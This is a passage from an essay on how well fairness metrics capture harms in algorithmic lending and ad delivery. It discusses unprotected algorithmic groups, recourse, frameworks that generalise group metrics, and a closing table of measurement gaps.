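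### Groups that the law does not list

In the study of the German furniture retailer, mistyping an email address helped predict default. Customers who make this mistake are not a protected group, and the mistake might not be a proxy for any protected trait. A group metric could compare their approval rate with other people's, but anti-discrimination law gives no reason to expect the two rates to be equal.

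Wachter argued in 2022 that groups created by algorithms can deserve protection. Her theory of "artificial immutability" holds that an algorithm can make other characteristics almost as hard to change as race, because people do not know which ones matter, cannot understand how the system defines them, or find that the definition keeps shifting. For example, a customer who does not know that typing errors affect credit has no reason to avoid them.

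One objection is that such protection would have no limit, because every variable in a credit model creates a group, including people who have missed payments, and a lender has to refuse someone. Instead of continually adding groups to the list, Wachter would ask whether people have enough control over the criteria to pursue important goals. Under this test, a lender could probably use a record of missed payments, since borrowers know that it matters and can improve it, but probably not a typing error.

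This limits the theory but leaves difficult cases. Local unemployment may predict default accurately even though no applicant can change it. If a lender published its full list of variables, applicants would gain control over some of them. But they could also change their phone or email provider just to raise their score, which would make the predictions less accurate.

Control is at least partly measurable. In 2019 Ustun and colleagues proposed testing for "recourse", the ability of a refused applicant to get approval by changing things within their power. In the earlier scorecard, an applicant could reduce their debts but could not change the college they had attended. An auditor could report the share of refused applicants who have recourse without first assigning anyone to a protected group. Someone would still have to decide whether it is reasonable to expect changes such as moving house.

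### The case for the existing metrics

Many of these criticisms concern how analysts use metrics. An analyst who counts impressions when the goal is to inform people is measuring the wrong outcome, and one who tests each advertiser's bids is testing the wrong decision. Measuring each person's exposure over a month would capture harms that accumulate, and grouping people by inferred race would capture harms from mistaken labels. In each case the analyst could still use an ordinary comparison between groups.

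*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) develops this defence into a general framework. The analyst specifies how much a decision is worth to the person and which features justify unequal treatment. The most popular group metrics are special cases of this framework. Equal opportunity, for example, assigns a value of 1 to approval and treats the ability to repay as the relevant feature. An analyst who thinks a loan is harmful can give it a negative value.

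The framework can also accommodate other principles of justice. The common group metrics are egalitarian, meaning that they call for equal results. An analyst could instead require the best possible result for the worst-off group, or a minimum for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues' minimum rate therefore fits within the same framework. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi observe that researchers have often proposed criteria with only a loose link to moral philosophy, which makes it hard to know when to use each one. Stating the value judgements openly would make that easier.

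Another argument for metrics is that regulators can check them, as Guidehouse did with Meta's variance, while a company can easily dismiss a complaint about stigma that nobody has tried to measure. Measured gaps in ad delivery and lending provided much of the evidence for the lawsuits and rulings described earlier.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) acknowledges that its own metrics can miss unfairness caused by badly measured data or by other biased institutions. If payday lenders report defaults but not repayments, for example, a credit model can look fair when judged against those incomplete records. Better records would solve much of that problem. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) draws on earlier work to argue more broadly that a fair distribution may mean little if it leaves unequal power in place. Equal access to payday loans, for instance, would not bring banks to neighbourhoods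 that lack them.

Some metrics also need technical fixes. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that some published formulas do not specify details such as the base of a logarithm. A group that receives half its expected share has a skew of −0.69 on LinkedIn's measure with natural logarithms, but would have a skew of −1 with base 2. Other measures produce scores within such a narrow range that very different recommendations look almost equally fair.

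Existing metrics can handle fairness under composition, accumulation and most levelling down if analysts measure the final outcome, follow individuals over time and check each group's absolute result. They can only partly capture harmful offers, because outcomes such as later debts are measurable but people can disagree about how much risk justifies withholding a loan ad. For depiction, association and artificial immutability, analysts need a moral or legal judgement before they know what to count.

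| Gap | What better measurement can supply | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful offers | Later debts or earnings of people who saw the ad, compared with a random group who did not | How much risk justifies withholding an offer |
| Combination | The final audience, including subgroups such as mothers | Which subgroups to check |
| Levelling down | Each group's reach or approvals before and after a correction | Whether equality matters when nobody gains, and what minimum to set |
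| Accumulation | Each person's total exposure or approvals over time | How to weigh different losses against each other |
| Depiction | Frequency per search, ratings and effects on beliefs | Which depictions are wrong even if they are rare or accurate |
| Wrong inference | Results by inferred group as well as by actual group | How strong an association must be |
| Groups without legal protection | The share of refused people who could change the result | Which criteria are acceptable |

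Platforms are much better placed than outsiders to collect the data in the middle column. Meta already divides users at random for advertisers' A/B tests, and could use the same method to withhold an ad from some users and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. But it would also need records from lenders or colleges to measure the effects of a loan or a college course.
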